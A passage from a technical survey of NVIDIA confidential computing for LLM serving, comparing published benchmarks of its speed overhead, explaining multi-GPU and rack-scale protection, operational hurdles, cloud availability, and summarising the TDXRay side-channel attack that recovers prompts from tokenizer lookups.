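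Moving the readback to a separate worker thread makes it asynchronous again. The copy still blocks the worker, but the main thread can keep launching steps. With this change and some related patches, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 and found that confidential mode changed speed by less than 1% at up to 32 simultaneous requests, which is within measurement noise. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

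The headline comparison, in which the speed loss falls from 35–39% to under 1%, is a little unfair because it compares an unpatched 8-billion-parameter model with a patched one nine times the size. The larger model's steps take longer, so it would have lost less speed even without the patch. The time per token is better evidence that the patch works. It fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds on a single GPU, which reportedly matches ordinary mode.

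Confidential mode used 29% more energy per token in the unpatched test with 64 requests, although they say it doesn't increase energy use because a waiting GPU draws less power. The GPU did draw less, 543 watts instead of 687, but it also produced far fewer tokens. Dividing power by throughput gives 0.080 joules per token in confidential mode and 0.062 in ordinary mode.

Yin and Wang found a cruder fix, which is to turn the overlap off. Their results with Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 and 128 simultaneous requests show how much the choice of baseline can change the answer:

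| Overlap between steps | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| On | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

The fair comparison is between 4,522 for an ordinary server with overlap on and 4,104 for confidential mode, a loss of 9%, because nobody running an ordinary server would turn overlap off. With overlap off in both modes, the loss is about 1%, and a vendor could honestly advertise that figure.

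Yin and Wang also tried a worker thread. At 512 simultaneous requests, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, closing about half the gap to the 6,020 reached in ordinary mode. Their figures don't support their claim that it closes up to 92% of the gap. The 92% appears to be the share of ordinary throughput that the server reached with the worker thread.

### A disagreement about the cause

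Yin and Wang profiled vLLM and traced nearly all of the slowdown to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, each of which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. They don't accept that commands are the main problem. When they turned off CUDA graphs, both modes slowed down equally, but confidential mode should have slowed down more if each command took longer in that mode.

Verma and Drean got the opposite result. On a B300, they found that a command took 7.4 microseconds in ordinary mode and 26 in confidential mode, and running vLLM without graphs added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead. Two teams have now directly measured the time per command and found it more than three times longer in confidential mode.

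The two explanations may apply to different loads. Yin and Wang profiled a server handling 128 requests, where confidential mode added about 8.7 milliseconds to each step. If their server also sent about 185 commands per step, those would account for only a quarter of the added time. At a batch size of eight, the same commands would account for the whole loss. It's doubtful that the small copies were slow in themselves, and they may have spent most of their time queueing behind other transfers. When Yin and Wang patched vLLM to reuse memory for the copies, throughput barely changed until they altered the schedule.

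The dispute matters less to someone running a server, because NVIDIA also names both commands and transfers as causes of the slowdown. It recommends using graphs and an asynchronous readback.

### The cost of each byte between GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer. At each layer, the GPUs must add up their partial results, an operation called an all-reduce, before they can continue. On Blackwell, confidential mode encrypts the NVLink traffic.

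Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on four B200s. Plain copies between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, depending on which part of the chip did the copying. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 16% loss that their table lists as 10%. In all-to-all, where every GPU sends different data to every other, bandwidth fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a 13% loss that the table also lists as 10%.

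Small messages slow down more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean found a similar delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell. They found nearly the same delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption can't be the main cause. They suspect the delay comes from work NVIDIA's firmware does before each exchange, but they couldn't check because the firmware is closed.

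To test the whole system, Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token, on eight B200s. With 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, confidential mode reduced speed by about 3%. They ran this setting five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and measured reductions of 3.6% and 2.8%.

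The length of the answer made a large difference:

| Tokens in each answer | Ordinary mode, tokens/s | Confidential mode, tokens/s | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% |

These are single runs. The setting in the last row averaged about 3% when repeated, and another single run of it gave 4.8%. The trend is still much larger than this noise.

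Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the difference between prefill and decode. During prefill, each all-reduce carries data for a thousand tokens or more, so NVLink's speed limits it. During decode, each request contributes one token per step, and the exchange is small enough to finish while the GPU reads from its own memory. Prefill runs once per request, so a longer answer spreads the prefill time over more tokens.

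This is probably part of the explanation, but bandwidth alone can't easily account for a 14.4% loss of throughput. An all-reduce at 156 GB/s takes 19% longer than one at 185 GB/s, so the GPUs would have to spend about 90% of their time exchanging data to lose that much. Something else is likely adding to the loss, possibly the overhead per command, which Asad and Grunseid found to be about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode.

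The operator can also reduce the traffic. Splitting the same model across four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Replacing tensor parallelism with methods that need no all-reduce in the attention layers helps with long prompts. When Qwen3.5-397B was split this way, the loss fell from 11% with 4,000-token prompts to 2% with 32,000-token prompts. For MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% over the same range.

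Confidential mode slows training, which has no decode phase to mask the overhead. Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU training runs lost 10% to 12% of throughput at 16-bit precision, and Verma and Drean's lost between 18% and 32%.

### How this compares with NVIDIA's own figures

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300s with patched versions of SGLang and a supporting library. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens, confidential mode reduced speed by 2.0% with four simultaneous requests and 7.5% with 128. With 8,192-token prompts, the loss stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%. NVIDIA introduces these results as "nearly identical (up to 98%)" performance, which understates the 7.5% loss.

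NVIDIA's figures agree well with Asad and Grunseid's. With 1,024 tokens in and out and 32 requests, NVIDIA measured a 6.3% loss. Asad and Grunseid measured 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another, although on a different model and chip. NVIDIA ran its ordinary-mode baseline with one SGLang option for faster exchange between GPUs turned off, so an operator who normally uses that option might lose more.

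Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a very large open model, on eight B300s using standard vLLM without the patches. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 54% with a single request and 32% with 128. With TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, the added delay per token could be as low as 1%. They also warn against speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. This normally speeds up generation, but it requires extra communication between the CPU and GPU, and on a single Blackwell GPU it raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70%.

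A light load can also hide the slowdown. When Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests per second, confidential mode appeared to reduce throughput by 1.1%, because the servers with and without it could both keep up at that rate.

### Results on the H100

The older H100 figures come from a wider range of people. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark from Phala, now mostly of historical interest. *Confidential LLM Inference* is by researchers at ETH Zurich, with support from Intel. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, examines a server that keeps switching between models. The most recent paper, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), is by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, which is part of Mozilla.

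| Study | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama-3.1-8B | As many requests as it can handle | 3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama-3.1-70B, compressed to 4 bits | Both of the above | About 0% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 NVL on Azure, AMD processor | Llama 2 7B | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4–7.5% |
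| *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, swapped in and out | 20-minute runs with 50-token answers | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |

Two of these studies reported the gap as a percentage of confidential throughput, so I converted their figures to percentages of ordinary throughput. The Murcia and IBM team reported that ordinary throughput was 45% to 70% higher than confidential throughput, which means confidential mode lost 31% to 41% (1/1.45 = 0.69 and 1/1.70 = 0.59). Wang and colleagues reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which convert to losses of about 15% and 17%.

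Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with confidential mode adding a fixed delay to each step. With one request at a time, it added 0.56 milliseconds per token to Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 to Phi-3-14B, a model nearly twice the size. Their result of about zero for the 70-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about large models in general, because that model generated only one token every 400 milliseconds, and half a millisecond is only about 0.1% of that. The H100 can read the model's roughly 35 GB of 4-bit weights from memory more than 100 times a second, so the software must have been very slow in both modes.

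Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, but in a second experiment the same server never finished more than about 1.5 per second. If the requests in the two experiments were similar, most of those in the first waited in a queue. The average times to the first token, about 280 seconds in ordinary mode and 341 in confidential mode, seem to support this. The 21.8% increase in waiting time would then mostly reflect the lost throughput. Their advice to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity is still sensible for a similar server. They also found that Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40.

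Confidential mode can slow Hopper GPUs considerably even when nobody is swapping models, so the low overheads in the table don't apply to every setup. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory, and reported an overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%. It isn't clear what the paper divided by to get these percentages. The time between tokens rose by 35% to 74%, which would fit a throughput loss of roughly 26% to 43%. Either way the loss is large, and it was worst with one request at a time. The test used a small model, 8-bit weights and a fast serving program, so each step was short and a fixed delay took up a larger share of it.

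Confidential mode seems to slow Blackwell more than Hopper. Verma and Drean found that a command takes 3.5 times as long in confidential mode on a B300 and twice as long on Hopper. The added delay is also a larger share of the total time on faster chips, because they finish everything else sooner. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell cards, and confidential mode slowed it by about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300.

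### Loading and swapping models

The encrypted route between the CPU and the GPU matters most when a lot of data crosses it at once. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for this route on the same B200 system. In their tests of different transfer sizes, the speed levels off at about 10 GB/s, but elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode. They don't explain why the two encrypted speeds differ. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB/s on a B300, so both figures may be real.

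Transferring the 16 GB of weights in Llama-3-8B would take 0.3 seconds in ordinary mode. In confidential mode it would take 1.6 seconds at 10 GB/s, or 4.6 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision has 140 GB of weights, which would take 2.7 seconds to transfer in ordinary mode and 14 or 40 seconds in confidential mode at the same two rates.

Slower model loading hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for a month. Attestation also adds little to the start-up time. *EnclaveX* measured about 1.2 seconds for the CPU and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine. But suppose a server loads Llama-3-8B, spends four seconds answering a batch of requests, and then loads another model of the same size. Each cycle takes 4.3 seconds in ordinary mode. In confidential mode, it takes 5.6 seconds if the model loads at 10 GB/s, which cuts throughput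 by 23%, and 8.6 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, which cuts it by half.

The Murcia and IBM team got such a high figure because of loading, which caused nearly all the difference between the two modes. Their server processed each batch at the same speed in both. With a 40-second deadline, it completed about 70% of requests on time in ordinary mode and 50% in confidential mode.

Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Programmers normally speed up transfers by using pinned memory, which the system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. In confidential mode the GPU can't do that, and Verma and Drean found that ordinary memory was faster, at 15 GB/s. Extra CPU threads don't help, because only one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU connection. Yin and Wang increased the transfer rate by opening several separate CUDA sessions on the same GPU, although Asad and Grunseid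 concluded that the only way to go faster is to use more GPUs. On an RTX Pro 6000, the rate rose from about 5 GB/s with one session to 35 GB/s with 24.

They used the same method to load GPT-OSS-120B, which cut the load time from 287 seconds to 8.4. Their abstract calls this a "34x model-load slowdown", but both times were measured in confidential mode. At the 11.3 GB/s they measured for a single session, the model's 63 GB should transfer in under six seconds. Most of the 287 seconds therefore came from vLLM's default loader, and giving that loader eight threads cut the load time to 57 seconds.

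An agent that moves its KV cache out of GPU memory faces the same slowdown whenever it needs the cache back. For the coding agent with 13 GB of cache, the transfer would take 1.3 seconds at 10 GB/s and 3.7 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, compared with a quarter of a second in ordinary mode. Yin and Wang tested a smaller case on a B300, with each request restoring 1.1 GiB. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. When they turned off the overlap between steps, the wait fell to 413 milliseconds, presumably because the cache transfer no longer competed with the small transfers that go with every step.

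## Why was it hard to extend the protection to many GPUs?

The models that companies most want to protect often don't fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B, the open model that NVIDIA used to benchmark Blackwell, has 397 billion parameters, which take up 397 GB at one byte each. The weights need at least five H100s with 80 GB of memory each. Five would leave only 3 GB for the KV cache and everything else, so in practice an operator would use all eight GPUs in a standard server. Three B200s, with 183 GB of usable memory each, would hold the weights with 152 GB to spare.

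GPUs that share a model have to exchange data while it runs. Even if each GPU's memory and its link to the CPU are protected, the operator could read that data on the links between GPUs, in the switches that join those links, or on the network if the model runs on several servers. NVIDIA extended its protection to these parts one at a time. By late 2026 it covered the GPUs inside one server, and NVIDIA had announced it for whole racks. Direct transfers between servers still didn't work in confidential mode.

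### One GPU for each virtual machine

The first version for Hopper allowed one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still give that limit for single-GPU mode on both Hopper and Blackwell, and describe it as temporary. A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight fits on one H100 with 10 GB left for the cache, but a much larger one doesn't fit. An eight-GPU server can run eight CVMs with one GPU each, which suits a service that needs many copies of a small model.

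The same release added the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for ordinary servers. Its memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA encrypts the data that passes between them and the GPU. The H100's memory is left unencrypted because it sits inside the package, which protects it. NVIDIA's rule seems to be that data needs encryption once it leaves the package, but its first mode for several GPUs let some data leave unencrypted.

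### Protected PCIe leaves the links between GPUs in plaintext

In Protected PCIe mode, one CVM gets all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The mode encrypts PCIe traffic between the CVM and the GPUs, but not NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's announcement of general availability lists the removal of NVLink encryption as a performance improvement, which suggests that an earlier version had it. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user recalled that encrypting NVLink on Hopper had "huge overheads". The reply said that Blackwell avoids this with encryption hardware built into NVLink.

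Because data crosses the links in plaintext, the CVM has to control every device on them. An operator who kept control of one GPU or switch might be able to use it to receive the other GPUs' data. NVIDIA therefore supports only one layout, with eight GPUs and four switches in a single virtual machine, and only in air-cooled servers. Attestation also covers the switches, so the customer has twelve devices to check besides the CPU.

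This keeps out an operator who works through software, but someone who can attach equipment to the circuit board could still learn a lot from the links. For example, if the eight GPUs run Llama-3-70B with tensor parallelism, they add up their partial results twice in each of the model's 80 layers. Each partial result has 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB at two bytes each, so every GPU contributes 160 partial results, about 2.6 MB, for each token.

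The numbers that GPUs exchange can reveal the prompt. Serving software often splits the embedding table, which turns each token into its first vector, across the GPUs. The GPUs then exchange these vectors before the first layer. If the model is public, an observer of this traffic can look up each vector in the table and find the token. If the weights are secret, the observer can't do this, but the same token still produces the same vector every time. The traffic is then a simple substitution cipher, which the observer could attack by counting how often each vector appears.

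The weights are safer, because each GPU normally receives its share of them over encrypted PCIe and keeps it. But an observer who recorded the inputs and outputs of individual layers would probably find it easier to train a copy of the model than someone who saw only its answers.

Tapping NVLink is hard because each Hopper GPU exchanges up to 900 GB/s over many parallel connections, and an attacker would have to record this traffic without disturbing the signal. But it doesn't require opening the chip package. According to Gu and colleagues, single-GPU mode should withstand an attacker who watches the traffic between processor and GPU. Protected PCIe gives up part of that protection to run larger models.

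It also can't replace its encryption keys while the CVM is running. An operator can therefore collect more and more ciphertext made with the same keys, and NVIDIA tells customers to decide how much to allow. NVIDIA also warns in the release notes that the application will crash if the IVs run out. If all 96 bits counted messages, running out would take longer than any server will last, so part of each IV presumably identifies the channel. The remedy in both cases is to shut down the CVM and start it again, which means repeating attestation and reloading the weights.

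### Blackwell encrypts NVLink

Blackwell had the hardware for encrypted NVLink before customers could use it. In the forum thread, a user created a CVM with eight GPUs and found that NVLink didn't appear. A reply promised support in a later release, and a user eventually confirmed that eight B200s worked with full encryption on driver version 590. The August 2025 release notes for version 580 had listed only single-GPU mode for the B200.

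Corvex (2026), an American cloud company, announced in March 2026 that it had completed a production deployment on B200 servers with encrypted NVLink and attestation of both CPU and GPUs. NVIDIA now says that B200 and B300 servers support up to eight GPUs in this configuration. In the speed tests, encryption only slightly reduced the throughput of a well-configured server.

Researchers outside NVIDIA have tested this mode's speed more closely than its security. Asad and Grunseid state that they assumed the protection worked and measured only its performance overhead. Gu and colleagues did examine security, but on a single H100. Customers who use encrypted NVLink therefore rely mostly on NVIDIA's description of its security.

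### From one server to a rack

The next step is a rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink. Much of the NVLink traffic runs through cables and switches outside the servers, where an attacker could reach it more easily than on a circuit board, so leaving it in plaintext would be harder to justify. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would start selling the Vera Rubin version of the rack in the second half of the year.

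NVIDIA treats the rack as one security domain, but it contains many servers, each with its own operating system. A verifier would have to check 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the switches, and confirm that they all belong to the same rack. If one fails, the customer needs a way to exclude it or must reject the whole rack. NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how this works.

In October 2026, NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, according to Jiemian News's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). But NVIDIA calls Rubin the first rack-scale TEE. If that's accurate, no single protected domain covers the whole of the older rack. Grace is NVIDIA's own processor and has neither TDX nor SEV-SNP, so the CVMs described so far wouldn't run on it unchanged.

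| System | GPUs protected together | Data between GPUs | Status in late 2026 | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | None | Shipping | Security and speed |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext | Shipping | Speed |
| B200 or B300 server | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Shipping | Speed |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Unclear | Unclear | Support announced in October 2026 | None known |
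| Rubin NVL8 server | Up to 8 | Encryption planned | Support announced in October 2026 | None known |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | In production, according to NVIDIA | None known |

### What confidential mode takes away

Fast multi-GPU software uses several shortcuts that let one device access another's memory. Confidential mode blocks some of them because the other device may be outside the TEE.

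The most important feature that becomes unavailable is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. An ordinary network card belongs to the operator, so giving it direct access would expose plaintext to the operator. Pinned host buffers, which network software normally uses when data has to pass through the CPU, are also unavailable, so this fallback route is slow.

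With switch multicast, a GPU sends its data once, and the switch copies it to all the other GPUs in the server. Without multicast, a GPU has to send the data seven times to reach seven others, or pass it along in stages. Asad and Grunseid found that one routine, which combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it, needed a new version that doesn't use multicast. Encryption can't be the whole reason multicast is blocked, because multicast is also unavailable in Protected PCIe mode, where NVLink traffic is plaintext.

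Protected PCIe also limits serving software. Programs such as vLLM usually run one process per GPU, and the processes can give each other access to their GPU memory. Protected PCIe doesn't allow this, and it supports only NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL. Asad and Grunseid found that sharing memory between processes did work on the B200, so a custom all-reduce could run there.

Operators also can't rent out fractions of a protected GPU. NVIDIA normally offers two ways to divide one GPU among several customers, MIG and vGPU, but its configuration template lists both as unsupported, so a customer with a small model has to pay for a whole GPU.

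### Why several servers are harder than one

Without GPUDirect RDMA, data from a GPU in one server takes a long route to a GPU in another:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and puts it in the staging buffer.

2. The first CVM decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the network.

3. The network card sends the ciphertext to the other server.

4. The second CVM decrypts it and encrypts it again for its own GPU.

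5. The second GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

The data is encrypted and decrypted three times. On an ordinary server, GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read the data directly from the GPU.

How much slow transfers delay inference depends on how the model is split. On a B200 in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid measured 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB transfers and 1.86 GB/s for 64 KB transfers. Both rates work out to a little over 30 microseconds per transfer, so small messages take about the same time whatever their size. If two servers split Llama-3-70B with tensor parallelism, each of the 160 exchanges per token requires two transfers, one out of a GPU and one into another. These transfers add 10 to 11 milliseconds per token, excluding network time. For comparison, an ordinary decode step for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, took 4.5 milliseconds in total.

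Pipeline parallelism slows down much less. The first server holds the first 40 layers and the second holds the rest, so data crosses between them once per token, adding under 0.1 milliseconds. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server anyway, because even an ordinary network is slower than NVLink. But losing GPUDirect RDMA would slow the largest mixture-of-experts services much more, because they spread their experts over many servers and each token may need an expert on another server at every mixture-of-experts layer.

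Slow transfers in confidential mode also affect services that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. Prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic and decode mostly needs fast memory, and if the same GPU does both, a long prompt can delay other users' tokens. Separating them avoids this delay, but the prefill GPU must then send the KV cache to the decode GPU. For a 10,000-token prompt to Llama-3-8B, the cache is 1.3 GB. A 400-gigabit network card could move it directly in about 26 milliseconds. In confidential mode, the cache takes about 130 milliseconds to leave the first GPU at 10 GB/s and another 130 milliseconds to enter the second, unless the software overlaps the two transfers.

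That delay might be acceptable for a long prompt. At 10 GB/s, one GPU's channel could carry the cache for about 76,000 tokens per second, which may be enough for a model this small. The harder problem is that a large cache transfer can delay the small transfers that every step needs, because they share the same channel. Asad and Grunseid say that separating prefill from decode is harder to integrate in confidential mode, but they didn't measure it, so these figures are only a rough guide. An operator can avoid the network by running the two phases on different GPUs within one eight-GPU CVM, but then has less freedom to choose how many GPUs each phase gets.

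### Letting devices into the CVM

TDISP, the standard for accepting a device into a CVM, could bring GPUDirect RDMA back. Intel's processor extension for it is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both follow the same general sequence:

1. Trusted firmware on the processor's side checks the device's certificate and sets up encryption for the PCIe link.

2. The firmware tells the device to lock its configuration, so that the host can no longer change it.

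3. The CVM examines the device's measurements and decides whether to accept it.

4. If the CVM accepts, the processor allows the device to read and write the CVM's private memory.

5. If anyone changes the locked settings later, the device enters an error state and loses its access.

To use GPUDirect RDMA, the CVM would have to accept both the GPU and the network card. The card could then fetch data from the GPU over an encrypted PCIe link, without a staging buffer. But the card's firmware would become part of the trusted computing base, and the card would have access to plaintext. The card would also have to encrypt the data before sending it, because the data would no longer pass through the CVM's software.

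The operator's own network encryption doesn't keep traffic secret from the operator. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, encrypts traffic across its backbone with a standard called MACsec. MACsec protects each link separately, and the equipment at either end decrypts the data, so an operator who controls that equipment could still read it. To prevent this, the two confidential virtual machines (CVMs), or network cards they have accepted, need to encrypt the data with keys that the operator doesn't have.

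By late 2026 there was little sign that customers could use any of this with NVIDIA's GPUs. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that the necessary hardware and driver support was "not yet shipping on this stack". Their server had a recent Intel Xeon processor and ran Linux 7.0.9, which is newer than the first kernel with any support for link encryption, so a new kernel is not enough. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists processors by TDX and SEV-SNP but doesn't mention TDX Connect or SEV-TIO. A processor that nominally supports either extension still needs matching firmware, a matching GPU driver and a suitable network card. Customers should assume that their data passes through the staging buffer unless the supplier can demonstrate otherwise.

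### Keeping a fleet running

Even on one server, confidential mode works only with particular combinations of hardware and software. NVIDIA ran its B300 benchmark with Ubuntu 25.10 and kernel 6.17 on the host, Ubuntu 24.04 and kernel 6.8 in the CVM, and specific versions of the driver, GPU firmware and CUDA. For confidential containers, *Supported Platforms* also specifies a patched version of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine. Lenovo Press's guide to Lenovo servers also lists required settings in the server's firmware. For instance, an operator who uses TDX must turn on SGX, which TDX needs for remote attestation.

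These lists go out of date quickly. NVIDIA issued its August 2025 release notes twice in one month, the second time to correct the firmware version needed for Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns readers to treat its contents as a snapshot. The lists are also inconsistent. *Supported Platforms* doesn't include the B300, although NVIDIA published a benchmark of it. Ubuntu 25.10, which that page requires on the host, is an interim release with only nine months of standard support. Being outdated doesn't by itself let a host read the CVM's memory, but an operator wouldn't want to run a large fleet on outdated hosts.

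An update that is simple on an ordinary server can also involve the key owner. CUDA normally lets programs built with a newer version run on a somewhat older driver, but the August 2025 notes list this as unsupported in confidential mode. If a new version of the serving software needs a newer CUDA, the operator needs a newer driver as well. The new driver changes both the image's hash and the GPU's measurements, so the key owner has to update its policy first. If the operator has 100 servers and updates ten a day, the broker must accept both versions for ten days and then stop accepting the old one.

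A single missing device can also disable the whole server, because Protected PCIe requires all eight GPUs and all four switches. An early version of Hopper's server firmware sometimes caused a GPU or switch to disappear after a power cycle. On an ordinary server, the other seven GPUs could keep working, but with Protected PCIe none can be used until somebody reboots the server.

Finding the cause of a slowdown is also harder, because confidential mode deliberately blocks detailed profiling. NVIDIA's Nsight tools can't trace what the GPU is doing, and Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's usual timer sometimes returned negative times. Some serving software uses that timer at start-up to choose the fastest version of each operation, so it could choose a slower one without reporting an error. Using a different clock on the GPU fixes this. Asad and Grunseid also found that earlier test runs could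 leave a GPU reporting 100% utilisation while it worked slowly. One early test showed a 16% slowdown for this reason, but after a reboot the true slowdown was 2%. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so engineers who use that mode to investigate have to work with test data.

Kubernetes automates some of this. The first full release of NVIDIA's design for confidential containers supports single H100s and H200s as well as Protected PCIe, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, and *Supported Platforms* now also lists groups of B200s. Each server is labeled with its confidential mode, so Kubernetes can send each job to a suitable server. NVIDIA doesn't support putting only some of a server's GPUs in confidential mode, so an operator with some customers who need that mode and others who don't has to assign whole servers to each group and guess how many each will need.

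The documentation is unclear about whether a server's GPUs can be split among virtual machines. *Supported Platforms* says that all of them must go to one virtual machine, even in single-GPU mode. Yet NVIDIA's example configuration has eight RTX PRO 6000 cards in single-GPU mode, which makes sense only if each card can have its own virtual machine. The one-machine rule probably applies only to multi-GPU mode, but an operator should test this before promising customers individual GPUs. Companies that use Red Hat's version of Kubernetes have another reason to wait, because Red Hat still classifies its support for confidential GPUs as a technology preview.

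A survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, suggests that many companies struggle with this work. VentureBeat reports that 18% of the organisations surveyed used confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. 84% had difficulty validating attestation, and 75% lacked people with the right skills. The survey covers confidential computing in general, and GPUs add more components to match and verify.

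### Where customers can rent it

Single confidential GPUs are the easiest to find. The H100 benchmarks ran on them in Microsoft Azure with AMD processors and in Google Cloud with Intel processors. Super Protocol (2026), which sells software for confidential machines, also lists Google's A3 series as supported. Servers and racks with several protected GPUs are newer, and providers' announcements often leave out details a customer needs.

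| Provider | Hardware | What the provider or NVIDIA has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | One H100, in the A3 series | Available, with Intel TDX |
| Google Cloud | GB300 NVL72 rack, in the A4X Max series | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | One H100 | Available, with AMD SEV-SNP |
| Corvex | B200 servers with encrypted NVLink | In production by March 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Rubin NVL8 servers | Hardware due by the end of 2026, with confidential mode to follow |
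| Nebius and Nscale | Not specified | Named by NVIDIA as supporting confidential computing |

In October, NVIDIA also named Azure and CoreWeave as supporting confidential computing, but didn't link either to a particular multi-GPU product. The announcement, as 界面新闻 reported it, lists no regions, so a hospital that must keep its records in one country can't tell from it whether a suitable machine exists there. The hospital would have to ask each provider about the region, the number of GPUs in one CVM, and whether NVLink is encrypted.

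The protection also depends on who controls the host software. CoreWeave plans to start with selected bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole, and NVIDIA launched a bare-metal version of confidential computing in October. NVIDIA documents this arrangement for AI labs, and it keeps out the data centre's owner but not the lab's own administrators. Some of the newest multi-GPU hardware may therefore protect model owners before it protects their users.

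## What attacks have worked, and what still leaks?

By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published an attack that reads weights or prompts directly out of an H100's protected memory. The attacks that have worked target the CPU. The CPU handles the prompt before the GPU receives it, and the customer's trust in the rest of the machine depends on the CPU's attestation. Some attacks need only control of the host's software, a threat a CVM is designed to withstand. Others require attaching equipment to the server, and Intel and AMD don't claim to stop those.

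### A hostile host can see which words the CPU looks up

Before a prompt goes to the GPU, a tokenizer in the CVM splits it into tokens. It looks up pieces of the text in the model's vocabulary, a table in the CVM's private memory. The processor encrypts this memory, but the host can still find out which parts of the table the tokenizer reads. Most models have a public vocabulary, so the host can often reconstruct the text from these reads.

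*TDXRay*, which Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, demonstrates an attack on Intel TDX. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access or special equipment. All three generations of TDX-enabled Intel Xeon processors that the researchers tested were vulnerable.

The attack finds which part of its memory a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is reading, in two steps. The hypervisor still manages the machine's memory, and Intel lets it temporarily block individual pages of a CVM's memory, for instance while moving the CVM to another server. When the CVM tries to use a blocked page, it stops, and an attacker who controls the host can see which page it tried to use. With Llama 3.2, a page holds about 59 vocabulary entries on average, so the attacker narrows this down using the processor's cache, a small, fast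 memory that the host shares with the CVM. By timing the host's own memory accesses, the attacker can tell which 64-byte piece of the page the CVM has just read.

The vocabulary is stored as many short lists. To look up "Hello", the tokenizer calculates which list the word belongs to and reads along it until it finds a match, so it might read the entry for "PAINT" first. The entries it reads, and the one where it stops, usually identify the token.

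The attacker first has to find the vocabulary in the CVM's memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and several thousand prompts sent to the service. The locations then stay the same until the program restarts, and the host can recover each user's prompt from a single recording.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
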